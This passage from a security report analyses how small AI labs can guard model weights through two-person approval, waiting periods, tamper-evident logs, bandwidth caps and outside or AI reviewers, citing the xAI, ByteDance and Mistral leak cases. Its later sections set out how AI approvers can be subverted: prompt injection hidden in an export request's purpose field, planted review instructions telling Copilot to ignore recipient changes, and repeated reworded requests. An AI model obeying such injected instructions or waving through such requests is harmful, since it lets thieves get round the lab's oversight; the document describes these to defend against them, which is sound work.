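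The benefit shrinks as more people become eligible, because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of people. Five people form ten pairs, while thirty people form 435. In a lab of thirty where any two can export a checkpoint, at least two people are compromised in about 3.6 percent of years. That is not far below the risk that the lab of five faces without approvals. The larger lab can reduce this to 0.1 percent by letting only five people take part in exports.

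Two-person approval rests on the weak assumption that the two people are independent. Li and colleagues quote a 1990 description by Ravi Sandhu and Sushil Jajodia, in which dividing a task works because "without their collusion the overall chain cannot take effect." In a small lab, however, two people can fail together without colluding.

Laptops are one common cause. A small lab often sets up every laptop from the same image, a standard copy of the operating system and programs, so one flaw in it can give an intruder everybody's login. Suppose such a flaw accounts for half of each person's 1 percent risk, so that all five are compromised together in 0.5 percent of years. The chance that at least two are compromised then rises to about 0.52 percent, more than five times the earlier figure. The chance that anyone is compromised falls to about 3 percent, because more of the compromises happen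 together. A second approval therefore cuts the risk by a factor of six instead of 50.

Labs can fix this technical problem cheaply by having approvers vote from a different kind of device, such as a phone that the lab doesn't manage with the same software. A physical security key that the approver has to touch also helps, because a remote intruder cannot touch it. An infected laptop can still display a false recipient, so the approver should also read the request on the separate device.

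Friendship is harder to deal with, because co-founders may have known each other for years, and one who decides to steal the weights may be able to recruit another. If a compromised person succeeds in recruiting a colleague in one case out of ten, that alone exposes the lab of five in about 0.5 percent of years, again around five times the independent figure. More often, the requester won't need an accomplice, because a friend who trusts Ines will approve her request without reading it, and will do the same for an intruder who writes in her name.

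A founder and an employee are a worse pair, because an employee who depends on the founder for a salary and a visa may feel unable to refuse the founder's request. If employees always approve what the founder asks for, a thief needs only the founder's login, and the lab is exposed in about 1.1 percent of years, roughly eleven times as often as if employees felt free to refuse. A written rule that anyone may refuse a founder's export without giving a reason costs nothing, although employees will believe it only after somebody has refused and kept their job. A lab could also require that a co-founder or a director approve the founder's requests.

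All of these figures depend on invented probabilities, so they are useful mainly for comparison. Under each assumption about shared failures, having a second person still makes the lab several times safer than having none, but far less safe than it would be if the two people's failures were independent. Two-person approval also still protects against the most ordinary case, in which an intruder has one researcher's login and the approver has no special reason to trust the request.

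### Approvals that become automatic

Two-person approval stops an intruder only if the approver refuses the intruder's request. People who approve a long series of legitimate requests may stop reading them. An approver who always clicks "yes" doesn't stop intruders, but does delay work and give the lab a false sense of security.

Even occasional mistakes by the approver matter. In the lab of five with independent risks, exactly one person is compromised in about 4.8 percent of years. The table shows how often the lab loses its weights, depending on the share of an intruder's export requests that the approver wrongly accepts. It assumes that the intruder makes one request when one person is compromised, and that two compromised people always succeed.

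| Bad requests that the approver accepts | Years in which a theft succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| 1 in 50 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.6% |
| 1 in 2 | 2.5% |
| All | 4.9% |

An approver who wrongly accepts one bad request in 50 doubles the risk. At higher error rates, the approver's attention matters more than the chance that two people are compromised at once. An intruder can also ask more than one person. If each of three colleagues would accept one bad request in ten, an intruder who asks them in turn succeeds about 27 percent of the time. After each refusal, the lab should tell everyone and block further requests from the account that made it until somebody has spoken to the account's owner.

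Product documentation describes what the software enforces, not how carefully people use it, so it can't establish the error rate of two-person approval. Laboratory experiments on joint dishonesty and hospital studies of double-checking medicines provide more direct evidence. Their error rates would need to be applied with care, since a nurse may check many medicines in a shift while an approver in a small lab may see one export a month.

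One remedy is to require few approvals. If the lab exports a checkpoint once a month and an intruder makes one request a year, one request in 13 is bad. If the lab also requires approval for 50 training reads a day, there are more than 12,000 good requests for that one bad one. The argument is plausible, and the lab loses nothing by following it, because it has other reasons not to require approval for training reads.

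A lab can also require stated reasons. Google lets a lab require one from both the requester and the approver, and keeps both in the record. These reasons can be too generic to be useful. In a sample approval in Google's documentation, the approver's reason is "Access allowed under existing policy", which would fit any request. A better form would ask for something that isn't in the request and that the approver has to look up, such as the recipient's address in the signed agreement. The log reviewer can check the answer later.

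In guidance that Thiergart and colleagues reproduce, NIST tells organizations to consider rotating dual authorization duties to reduce the risk of collusion. For example, in a lab of five, a dishonest researcher with one accomplice can always get a request approved if they can choose the approver. If the system picks one of the four colleagues at random, the scheme works one time in four, and the other three times an honest colleague sees the request. NIST cites no data on whether rotation reduces collusion.

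But a randomly chosen approver is reachable only 80 percent of the time, so the lab loses most of the availability it gained by having five people. It can recover some of that by reassigning the request to another colleague after a few hours. A dishonest requester could then wait to ask until the honest colleagues are unreachable, so the log reviewer should look at reassigned requests. In a lab of three, the system can choose between only two people, and a lab of two cannot rotate approvers.

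The remaining remedy is to send approvers requests they should refuse. AWS's test approvals check only whether approvers respond, so an approver who says yes to everything passes. A lab could have one researcher write a request with a wrong recipient, an expired agreement or an unusually vague purpose, and use a worthless file in case someone approves it. The requests have to look ordinary, and the approvers should know that tests happen but not when.

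A small lab can run only a few tests of whether an approver refuses bad requests, which limits what it can learn. If the lab tests quarterly, an approver who accepts half of all bad requests has about a 6 percent chance of refusing all four in a year, so the lab will probably notice the problem. An approver who accepts one in five has a 41 percent chance of refusing all four. To be 95 percent confident that an approver accepts fewer than one bad request in 50, the lab would need 149 correct refusals in a row, and that many tests would make approving a routine.

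Of the four remedies, only the tests produce evidence about the lab's own approvers. NIST and the cloud providers recommend or support the other three but don't report how much those remedies reduce wrong approvals. The lab can also learn what to fix from a failed test. If Jonas approved a copy to the wrong company because its name looked familiar, the lab can replace the free-text recipient field with a list of testers who have signed an agreement, and treat any addition to that list as a rule change.

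## Automated steps, waiting periods and logs in place of a person

A second approver may be asleep, on leave or too trusting to refuse, so a lab can automate part of the approver's work. Programs can handle the checkpoints so that people don't need access to them, a delay before an export can give colleagues time to object, and a log that nobody can rewrite can record what happened. These controls work only as long as the people they constrain cannot change the software.

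### Programs that hold the files

A machine identity is an account that belongs to a program instead of a person. The lab gives the account its permissions, and the program typically gets a temporary credential from the cloud provider when it starts, so researchers have no password to keep on a laptop.

In the lab of five, Ines might submit a change to the training code. A scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to machines, starts the job under its machine identity. The job reads the latest checkpoint, trains, and writes new checkpoints to storage. Ines sees the charts and error messages, but her account cannot open the checkpoint files. The lab can then withdraw the standing access that all five researchers had. This restricts their work less than it might seem to because, as RAND points out, most uses of weights don't require free access to the whole file.

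Each kind of job needs its own identity, because one identity with every permission would be as dangerous as an all-powerful researcher.

| Job | What it may do | What the lab should block |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Read the run's checkpoints and write new ones | Overwriting or deleting old ones, and connecting to outside addresses |
| Evaluation | Read one checkpoint | Writing to checkpoint storage |
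| Export | Copy an approved file to an approved recipient | Any other file or recipient |
| Clean-up | Mark old checkpoints for deletion | Deleting backups |

These jobs take over daily custody of the checkpoints, but people still do the authorizing, even if it appears automated. If the export job sends files only to testers on a list, whoever wrote the list authorized those transfers, perhaps months earlier.

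Automation reduces the number of logins that give direct access to the checkpoints, without requiring anyone to approve requests. At the 1 percent yearly risk assumed earlier for each person, the chance that at least one of five researchers is compromised in a given year is about 4.9 percent. If only the two administrators can reach the files directly, the chance that someone with direct access is compromised falls to about 2 percent.

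That holds only if researchers cannot copy the weights through their own training code. Thiergart and colleagues keep unreviewed code away from the weights by running experiments in a separate part of the network. A small lab could do something similar by letting researchers run any code on a small test model but requiring a colleague to review code before it runs on the real one. Somebody will occasionally need to open a damaged checkpoint by hand, and the lab can give that person a temporary role to do so.

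### Waiting periods

With a waiting period, the system announces each request to the whole lab and carries it out after a set time unless somebody cancels it. Under two-person approval, a request that nobody answers expires instead. If Ines asks on Monday morning to send a checkpoint to a tester, the system tells everyone the file name, the recipient and the purpose. The export job runs on Thursday morning unless one of the five stops it.

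With a waiting period, a checkpoint export doesn't need an approver's agreement, and it goes ahead unless anyone objects in time. This suits a lab whose approver is often out of reach. If two founders are each reachable 80 percent of the time, one approval request in five goes unanswered, but with a waiting period those exports can still happen.

The drawback is that an intruder's request also goes ahead if nobody sees it. If the other founder reads notices on four working days out of five, independently from day to day, a bad request goes unseen 20 percent of the time with a one-day delay, 4 percent with two days and 0.8 percent with three. Real absences last longer, so a founder on a week's holiday may miss the entire waiting period, and an intruder who can read the shared calendar will choose that week. The lab can pause the waiting period while the other founder is away, but this brings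 back some of the delays it wanted to avoid.

On the same assumptions, all four colleagues in a lab of five would miss a one-day notice only 0.16 percent of the time. But those who see the notice may not check it, because each may assume that somebody else has. A simple fix is to name one person each week to check every notice.

A waiting period also protects people from misuse of their accounts by others. If an intruder uses Ines's login to request an export, Ines receives notice of a request she didn't make. A founder who works alone can also benefit, as long as the notice goes to a device the intruder doesn't control. The waiting period doesn't stop a dishonest founder, who will let it run out.

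Delays work especially well for deletions. The storage system can hide a deleted checkpoint immediately but keep it for 30 days. A researcher who deletes the wrong directory will often find out when the next job fails to load its checkpoint, and can then restore the directory. At $20 per terabyte per month, keeping 100 deleted checkpoints of 800 gigabytes each for 30 days costs about $1,600.

Waiting periods are harder to use for exports because a tester may need the file today. The lab can let a colleague's approval end the wait early, but an intruder can then succeed if either a colleague approves the export carelessly or nobody reads the notice before the wait ends. A lab with private weights would do better to require approval for exports and use waiting periods for deletions and changes to the access rules.

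### Logs and hashes that nobody can rewrite

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. A common method, SHA-256, produces 32 bytes however large the file is. Changing a single weight changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash.

When a training job finishes a checkpoint, the job computes the file's hash and sends it to write-once storage, along with the time, the job's name and the version of the code. Nobody, not even an administrator, can alter or delete the entry before a set date. Before anyone resumes training from the checkpoint or releases it, another program computes the hash again and compares the two. At two gigabytes per second, checking an 800-gigabyte file takes less than seven minutes.

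RAND lists hashes, checksums and digital signatures as ways to verify weights, but they protect against different threats. A checksum catches damage from a faulty disk, but somebody who deliberately alters the file can compute a new checksum to match. They can also replace a hash stored beside the file, so the lab should keep the hash somewhere the operator can't access. A digital signature shows that somebody signed the file with a particular secret key, so its reliability depends on how well the lab controls that key.

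The lab can send its access log to the same storage. If each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, removing or editing an entry breaks the chain. Missing entries at the end don't break it, so the system should also write a test entry every minute and alert somebody when several in a row fail to arrive.

This arrangement handles recording and part of reconciling, since a program can match exports to approvals. But write-once storage preserves false entries along with true ones, and it can't preserve entries that never reach it. Some products also offer a weaker lock that a privileged user can remove. A matching hash shows only that the file hasn't changed since the job recorded its hash, so a checkpoint that was already faulty will pass. Somebody else still has to read the log and act on it.

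### The sole administrator

All three substitutes face the same objection, which runs as follows:

1. A program separates duties only if it stops a person from doing something alone.
2. What it stops depends on its code and settings.
3. Anyone who can change the code and settings alone can therefore remove the obstacle.
4. In a small lab, the people with the most power over the checkpoints can usually make those changes alone.

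The program therefore constrains everyone except the people the lab most needs to constrain. The first three premises are hard to deny. The fourth describes how small labs usually set up their accounts, which they can change.

In the lab of five, the objection applies fully to both administrators. At 11:00 one evening, an administrator, or an intruder with an administrator's login, redirects the log to a folder that nobody reads. At 11:02 they cut the waiting period from three days to zero. At 11:03 they add a new recipient to the export job, and by 11:15 the job has sent out an 800-gigabyte checkpoint over a 10-gigabit connection. They restore all three settings by 11:20. The log that the reviewer sees on Friday is missing 20 minutes, and the reviewer may not notice the gap.

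The other three researchers cannot do any of this, so automation has still reduced the number of people the lab must guard against from five to two.

One remedy is to send the log to a separate account that neither administrator can enter. This is like the outside director's account described earlier, except that a third researcher owns it. If log entries reach the account quickly enough, the last one to arrive records the command to redirect the log, and an alarm follows when the test entries stop. This doesn't prevent the theft. Because the third researcher becomes the sole administrator of the log, the storage should be write-once, though whoever can close the account may still be able to destroy the storage with it.

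Requiring review of configuration changes offers more protection, because the review happens before a change takes effect. The lab keeps its settings as text files in its code repository. A program applies a change only after a second person approves it, and the administrators give up the power to change settings by hand. That would block all three of the evening's changes. But the program now has every power the administrators gave up, and somebody maintains it, so the lab also has to require review for changes to the program and for switching off the review requirement in the repository. A tired reviewer can also miss one bad line in a long change.

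The last way around these rules is usually the root login, which comes with the cloud account and overrides almost everything else in it. The lab can split this login by giving the password to one person and the physical security key to another. Neither can then log in alone, but once they have logged in together, the person at the keyboard can do anything the other doesn't notice. If the password or key is lost, the lab may be locked out in an emergency. Password resets are a less obvious weakness, because they often go to an email address. If the person with the security key also runs the company's email, they may be able to reset the password and log in alone.

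| Remedy | Effect on the 11:00 theft | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Separate logging account | Reveals it, probably within minutes | The copy still leaves |
| Reviewed configuration changes | Blocks it | The program that applies the changes, careless reviewers and the root login |
| Split root credentials | None, because an ordinary administrator's login is enough | Password resets and lost credentials |

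The lab needs automated steps, waiting periods and logs together, because each covers a gap in the others. Ultimate control then rests with two people who have to act together, and with a cloud provider that the lab has to trust. Splitting the root login takes two people and the logging account takes a third, so a lab of five can do this with its own staff, but two founders would have to find the third person elsewhere.

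### Why later review works better for money

A critic could accept all of these remedies and still object that a log comes too late. The objection begins with payments, where later review works because a payment leaves a trail to an account and a bank can sometimes freeze or reverse it. Thieves may spend the money or move it abroad first, but a firm that discovers a false payment quickly has some chance of getting it back.

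The second premise is that nobody can recall a copied checkpoint. The thief can make more copies in minutes, and a court can order their deletion but cannot be sure that all of them will be found. According to RAND, at least one leading model, and possibly a second, had leaked beyond recall by 2024. A stolen model may lose commercial value as better ones appear, but the lab recovers nothing in the meantime, and people can still use the model to do any harm it is capable of.

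The third premise is that people read a log only after the copying has finished. If so, logs can deter theft and support legal action, but they cannot prevent the loss. The deterrence is also uneven, because an employee with a career and a local address has much more reason to fear a lawsuit than an intruder in another country who uses an employee's login.

The third premise is the weakest because it depends on how long copying takes. No reviewer will catch a copy that takes eleven minutes, but an ordinary weekly review can interrupt one that takes weeks.

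### Making a copy slow enough to notice

Thiergart and colleagues propose hardware that limits how fast data can leave the part of the network that holds the weights. The limit restricts theft even if nobody detects the attempt. They give no figure and tell each lab to set one according to the model's size and the attackers it expects. The calculation is simple:

time in seconds = 8 × file size in bytes ÷ cap in bits per second

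The table applies it to an 800-gigabyte checkpoint. Before sending the file, a thief could also shrink it to 200 gigabytes by storing each weight in half a byte instead of two, though this usually makes the model somewhat worse. The last column gives the time for the smaller file.

| Outbound speed | 800 gigabytes | 200 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 11 minutes | 3 minutes |
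| 100 megabits per second | 18 hours | 4.4 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 7.4 days | 1.9 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 74 days | 19 days |

The lab should cap outgoing bandwidth so that sending out the smaller copy takes longer than the gap between log reviews. The cap must be below about 2.6 megabits per second for weekly reviews or about 18 megabits per second for daily reviews, so a lab that reviews its logs more often can give its researchers a faster connection.

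A cap of 1 megabit per second lets out 10.8 gigabytes a day, which is plenty for charts, error messages and text. If the researchers normally use 2 gigabytes, a thief could use the other 8.8 to send out the smaller copy in about 23 days. Daily traffic would then be more than five times its usual level, which a reviewer should notice. A thief could take less each day, so the lab also needs to track totals over several months.

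Thiergart and colleagues note that the cap works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that legitimately leave. This may not hold for a popular service, which sends out a lot of text. Trinity Large's preview handled over 80.6 billion tokens on peak days. If all of those had been output, at four bytes each, they would have come to about 320 gigabytes a day. A cap that allowed this much text would also let an 800-gigabyte file out in two and a half days.

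A bandwidth cap gives almost no protection to a lab that starts from a public model and trains only a small set of additional weights, as many labs do. If those weights take up 200 megabytes, a thief can copy them out in about 27 minutes even at 1 megabit per second, then download the public model separately.

The lab's own exports need a different route, because a tester can't wait 74 days for a checkpoint. Under the SL5 draft, large transfers go on encrypted physical media. A small lab could let the tester use the model on the lab's machines, or lift the cap for a single export after a colleague approves it.

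Most small labs rent their machines and cannot install hardware on the provider's network, so their cap on outbound data is a software setting. An administrator can change it unless the lab requires review. Storage services can sometimes copy files directly between customers' accounts without using the lab's outbound connection, so the lab has to block such copies separately.

### What xAI alleges

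In August 2025, Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li. xAI's *Complaint* (2025), which gives only the company's side, alleges that on Friday, July 25, Li copied confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage after renaming and compressing them, and that he deleted his browser history and system logs. He was one of about the first 20 engineers and had access to components throughout xAI's technology. He resigned the following Monday and left on August 1, when he signed a statement that he had returned everything.

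xAI says it discovered the copying on August 11, during a routine review of logs from software meant to detect and prevent such transfers. It also says that Li, with his lawyer present, admitted taking the files and hiding his tracks. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) describes the accusation as theft of the "entire code base", so the case is useful for checkpoints mainly by analogy.

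If xAI's account is right, deleting the system logs did not hide the copying because the security software had kept another record. That supports keeping logs where the person they describe cannot reach them. Nobody read that record for 17 days. A daily review would probably have caught the copying on the Monday that Li resigned, and a review every Friday would have caught it by his last day. xAI says it instead relied on his signed statement and let him leave without further investigation. A small lab can avoid this with little effort by reading the past few months of a person's log entries as soon as they resign.

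The other substitutes would have helped less. Engineers have to read source code to do their jobs, so the lab can't reserve access for a machine identity. A waiting period affects only people who ask for an export. Even a cap of 1 megabit per second would have let 2 gigabytes of compressed code out in under four and a half hours. Checkpoints are easier to protect in all these respects, provided they never reach a laptop. xAI lists a SOC 2 report and a baseline of NIST 800-171 rules among its safeguards, so by its own account these did not prevent the copying.

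The log did support legal action. On September 2, 39 days after the alleged copying, Judge Rita Lin signed the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *[Proposed] Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025). It required Li to hand over his devices and accounts for examination, and barred him from generative AI work at OpenAI or any other competitor until xAI confirmed that its files had been deleted. The order was temporary and did not decide whether the allegations were true, or whether Li could refuse some of its demands to avoid incriminating himself.

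A court can restrict a person in this way, but it can't establish that no other copy exists. xAI alleges that Li changed the password to the most important account on the day the company sent its demand letter, then said he couldn't remember the password.

xAI had less success suing the alleged beneficiary, OpenAI, which had offered Li a job. Judge Lin dismissed that case in February 2026 but allowed xAI to amend it (Daily Journal, *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend*, 2026). She dismissed it for good in June, finding that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to steal trade secrets (South China Morning Post, *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI says that Li never worked there and that it never obtained xAI's secrets (International Business Times UK, *Elon Musk Suffers Second Court Blow In A Month*). A log can show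 that a file left a laptop, but a lab needs other evidence to show that a competitor asked for it or used it.

### The intern at ByteDance

In a public statement in October 2024, ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, said it had dismissed an intern that August for maliciously interfering with the training of a model in a research project. It added that its commercial projects and large language models were unaffected, and that online claims of more than 8,000 affected chips and losses above $10 million were seriously exaggerated. This is the company's own account, and it doesn't explain how the intern interfered with the training. ByteDance is a very large company, so a shortage of staff can't explain the incident.

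The missing detail determines which substitute would have helped. If somebody edits a job's code or settings, a required review lets a colleague catch the change before the job runs. If somebody replaces a checkpoint in storage, its hash won't match when the next job loads it. But if harmful code runs inside the job, the job writes a spoiled checkpoint and records a correct hash of it. The lab would then have to notice that the model was learning badly, which researchers may at first blame on an ordinary bug.

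The irreversibility objection is weaker here, because a lab can return to an earlier checkpoint and train again. On 2,048 chips at $2 per chip-hour, each repeated day costs about $98,000, so two weeks of undetected interference would cost nearly $1.4 million. The lab also needs a checkpoint from before the interference began. If it deletes checkpoints after seven days and takes 14 to notice the problem, every remaining copy is compromised. It should therefore keep some checkpoints in write-once storage for longer than it expects sabotage to go unnoticed.

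## Outsiders and AI agents as the second party

Two founders who want someone independent to review their export log have to look outside the company or give the job to software. Some will consider an AI agent, a program in which a language model chooses the steps of a task and carries them out. Outsiders or agents add protection only if they would block or expose a bad request.

### Four tests for a second party

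A second account does not prove that there is a second person. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is a framework for protecting software from tampering. *Source integrity threats*, a page from an earlier version of SLSA, describes a "sock puppet" attack, in which somebody proposes a change from one account and approves it from another. Under the framework, software producers should match every account to a distinct person.

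The second party needs credentials that the person requesting an export cannot control. Nobody who requests exports should be able to reset the second party's password or read the mailbox that receives the reset link. An outside director who votes from a lab email address does not meet this requirement, because an administrator can take over the mailbox and vote in the director's name.

Outsiders must also be free to refuse. A consultant whose contract a founder can end at short notice is in much the same position as an employee whose visa depends on the founder. A lab can strengthen the consultant's position by paying a fixed fee and requiring the board's agreement to end the contract early.

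The third test is whether they know enough to judge, including what the software will do once they agree. The current version of the framework, SLSA's *Source*, requires the system to show reviewers clearly what accepting a change would do. A lab's approval page could likewise show the exact file, its size and the recipient's address instead of the name of a script.

Finally, the second party has to respond soon enough to be useful, and how soon depends on the duty. A tester may need an approval the same day, while a reviewer checking for forgotten permissions can take a week.

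### Six kinds of outsider

The Office of the Washington State Auditor lets a city with one accountant use a council member or a paid contractor as the second party. Labs have a wider choice of outsiders, including key escrow agents, which hold a key for a customer and release it when agreed conditions are met. The table gives expected results, which may vary with the contract and the people involved.

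| Outsider | Separate credentials | Free to refuse | Knows enough | Time to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board member | Yes, outside the lab's own email | Yes, unless the founders can remove them | Depends on the person | Hours or days |
| Investor | Yes | Yes, but may want a quick release | Seldom on technical matters | Days |
| Part-time security chief | Yes, on their own device | Only with a protected contract | Yes | Hours on working days |
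| Monitoring firm | Yes | Usually, if it has many clients | About logs, but not the lab's reasons | Minutes, if the contract covers nights |
| Key escrow agent | Yes | Yes, within the written conditions | About the conditions only | Set by contract |
| Compute provider | Yes | Its software obeys any valid login | About commands, but not the reasons | Immediate for software, slower for staff |

A monitoring firm and a board member can make up for each other's weaknesses. The firm can watch the log at night and notice a copy sent to an unfamiliar address, and the board member can ask the founders why it went there. Letting an investor read the log is riskier if they also own part of a competitor, because export records show which companies are testing the model.

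The compute provider already stores the lab's files and runs the machines that decrypt them, so giving it a share of the key does little to separate duties, particularly if the lab encrypts its checkpoints partly to protect them from the provider's staff.

A lab also has to word its rule so that it really requires an outsider. If both founders sit on the board, they can satisfy a rule that asks for a founder and a different person who is a director. The algebra that Li and Wang built for such rules can exclude people, using ¬ for "not" and ⊓ to require one person to meet two conditions:

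Founder ⊗ (Director ⊓ ¬Founder)

This rule requires a founder and a director who isn't a founder. The lab could also write the rule to exclude named people, such as a founder's spouse who sits on the board.

### Reviewing, approving and holding a key

Reviewing logs is a good first job to give an outsider because it requires no access to the weights. An intruder who takes over the reviewer's account learns what the lab exports and to whom, and might suppress an alarm, but still cannot copy a checkpoint. The lab can also keep working for a few days if the reviewer resigns and it needs to find another.

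An outside approver is a new target for anyone who wants the weights, and can also delay the lab's work. How much either matters depends on whether the outsider can approve in place of a colleague or must approve as well. Suppose that in a lab of two founders, the founder asked to approve a request can be reached in time 80 percent of the time and accepts one bad request in ten. An outside director can be reached in time half the time and, knowing less about the work, accepts one bad request in four. The table assumes that the two are independent, and that an intruder can wait until each of them is reachable.

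| Who must agree | Good requests that get an answer in time | Bad requests that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| The other founder | 80% | 10% |
| Either the founder or the director | 90% | 33% |
| Both | 40% | 2.5% |

Accepting approval from either the founder or the director makes the lab a little faster but more than triples the chance that a bad request succeeds, because an intruder can try the director after the founder refuses. Requiring both approvals makes theft much harder, but 60 percent of legitimate requests then miss the deadline. Two founders could require both only for actions that can wait, such as changing the access rules or deleting backups.

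An outside key holder is less of a danger, because one share of a split key reveals nothing about the key. In the scheme described earlier, any two of three shares recover the key. If each founder's share has a 1 percent yearly chance of theft and the outsider's has a 5 percent chance, a thief obtains two shares in about 0.11 percent of years. That is nearly four times the risk if all three shares had a 1 percent chance, but still far below the 1 percent risk of leaving the whole key with one founder. The outsider also cannot block the lab, since the two founders can combine their own shares.

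One founder and the outsider can also open the file together, which matters if the founders fall out. The contract should therefore require the escrow agent to notify the other founder and wait several days before releasing its share. It should also state what happens to the share if the escrow agent goes out of business.

### The Mistral leak

Some outsiders receive the weights, which exposes a checkpoint far more than letting them review logs does. On or about January 28, 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted an unfamiliar language model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and an anonymous user linked to it on the message board 4chan the same day. People soon suspected that it came from the French company Mistral, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that "an over-enthusiastic employee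 of one of our early access customers" had leaked it.

Mensch described the file as a quantised and watermarked copy of an old model. Quantising stores each weight in less space, and a watermark is a hidden mark that can help trace a copy. VentureBeat doesn't explain how Mistral identified the source, and the files were still online when it published. Mensch apparently left a comment on the download page suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution", instead of demanding the model's removal.

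A second approver inside Mistral would probably have approved this copy, because the company wanted early customers to have the model. A log review would have shown an authorized transfer to a known recipient. Separation of duties inside a lab covers the decision to send a file, but what happens to the file afterward depends on the recipient's own controls. Mensch said that Mistral had distributed the model "quite openly", so the case is better evidence of how a checkpoint can leak than of how much damage a leak does.

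The number of people with access at the recipient can matter more than the number at the lab. If each person has the 1 percent yearly risk of compromise assumed earlier for researchers, a customer with 20 employees who can open the checkpoint has about an 18 percent chance each year that at least one is compromised, compared with 4.9 percent for the whole lab of five. A lab could ask the customer to name the few people who will have access, or let the customer use the model on the lab's machines without receiving the file.

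Honest recipients can also help detect improper exports. The Office of the Washington State Auditor suggests that a small office post a sign telling customers to expect a receipt, which prompts the cashier to record the payment. Similarly, a lab could tell testers to expect a separate notice from the log reviewer with every checkpoint, and ask them to call a director if a file arrives without one. This might catch a wrong file sent to an honest tester, but not a file sent to an accomplice.

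### Agents that add no person

If Ines runs an agent under her own account and asks it to approve her export, anyone who steals her login controls both the request and the approval. The agent has no separate credentials, and no second person is involved. The log records both steps under her name, so it may not show that an agent was involved.

NIST is considering a project on this problem. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) propose giving agents identities that access-control systems can distinguish from human ones, and linking each agent to the user it acts for. The lab's software could then detect that Ines's agent was approving her request and reject the approval as self-approval.

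A separate login is not enough if the requester can edit the agent's instructions or permissions. Ines could tell the agent to treat every export to a certain company as routine, then submit one. SLSA uses the term "trusted robot" only for automation whose identity and code no one can influence alone. If a small lab uses its own model as the reviewer, the researchers who train the model can also change how it behaves, and someone who tampers with the checkpoint could weaken the reviewer that is supposed to protect it.

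Code review shows how easily a requester can influence an AI reviewer, which matters to a lab that keeps its access rules and export settings in a code repository. On the code-hosting service GitHub, a programmer proposes a change in a pull request, and the lab can require an approval before the change takes effect. GitHub announced in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) that its AI assistant, Copilot, can give an approval that counts towards this requirement. The feature is in public preview and off by default.

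According to GitHub, Copilot takes its review instructions from the branch that contains the proposed change, so that programmers can test new instructions before adopting them. A researcher could propose a new export recipient and, in the same branch, add an instruction to ignore changes to the recipient list. Copilot might still flag the change, but the researcher would have written some of the instructions for reviewing it.

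Administrators can limit which files Copilot may approve. A lab that uses Copilot's approvals should exclude its access rules, its export settings and every file from which Copilot takes instructions. Those instruction files include some named for other companies' AI tools, such as CLAUDE.md and GEMINI.md. A repository administrator can also switch Copilot's approvals on, so the lab should treat that switch as an approval setting, which nobody may change alone.

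Several agents can also do together what the lab would not let any one of them do. *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap* (Acciarri and Sullivan, 2026) describes an unnamed technology company whose agents handled sales, accounting, purchasing and pay in separate systems. Each agent passed its access review, but over nine months the agents together produced 87 cases in which a salesperson's commission exceeded the profit on the deal. Acciarri and Sullivan work for PwC, a consulting firm that sells advice on such problems, and the example may be illustrative rather than real.

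One recommendation is to judge separation of duties across the whole chain of agents. In a lab, one agent might add a recipient, another grant a temporary role and a third copy the checkpoint. If one employee can start and direct all three, the lab should count them as that employee.

### An agent that a colleague configures

Suppose instead that Karim configures the agent that checks Ines's requests, and Ines cannot alter it. The agent passes the first test with respect to Ines. The second person is Karim, because he decides in advance which requests the agent may accept. He can be asleep when a request arrives, but the lab still needs both of them. Karim's own requests need a different reviewer.

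COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) similarly calls for each AI tool to have a named owner who has the authority to change it and is accountable for the results. COSO also wants different people to configure AI settings and to approve or review the outputs, according to Accounting Today's *COSO releases guidance on internal controls for AI*. If Karim configures the agent, somebody else should check a sample of its decisions. A lab of two would struggle to follow this advice without an outsider.

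An agent is well suited to checking a request against explicit rules. It can find the signed agreement, compare the recipient's address, confirm that the agreement hasn't expired and check the log for the export afterwards. It is also fast; GitHub says Copilot usually finishes a code review in under 30 seconds. The agent has no job to lose and no friendship with the requester, so it lacks two of the usual human reasons to give in.

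An AI agent is much less able than a colleague to judge why somebody wants a checkpoint. A colleague can phone Ines and learn that she knows nothing about the request made from her account. Copilot cannot see replies to its review comments. A lab could build an agent that asks questions, but an intruder who controls Ines's account would answer them.

The requester can also try again. COSO warns that generative AI is probabilistic, so similar requests may get different answers. Suppose an agent wrongly accepts a bad request 5 percent of the time, and an intruder submits 20 reworded versions. If the outcomes are independent, at least one version succeeds about 64 percent of the time. A human approver would probably become suspicious long before the twentieth attempt. The lab should therefore send a request to a person after the agent's first refusal and block further attempts from that account.

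An agent is also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads and the model follows them as if they came from its operator. A requester could put such instructions in the purpose field of an export request. The lab can reduce this risk by giving the agent only fixed fields, such as a file number and a recipient from a list, and leaving the free text to a human. But the agent then loses most of the information it could use to judge the purpose.

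### Errors that copies share

Many labs now have agents write code and may want another agent to review it. In August, GitHub (2026) extended Copilot's reviews to changes written by bots, including Copilot's own coding agent. A reviewer built on the same model as the author is likely to miss some flaws for the same reason that the author introduced them.

Suppose a reviewer misses one flaw in five when its errors are independent of the author's. In a second case, half of all flaws come from a blind spot shared by the author and every copy of the model, so no copy detects them. The table shows the share of flawed changes that pass when every reviewer must approve.

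| Copies that review the change | Independent errors | Half of flaws from a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 60% |
| 2 | 4% | 52% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 50.4% |

These percentages are invented, but they show why adding more copies is a poor remedy. In the second case, the lab misses at least 50 percent of the flaws, however many copies it runs. A single reviewer using a different model would miss 28 percent if that model shared the blind spot for only a tenth of the flaws.

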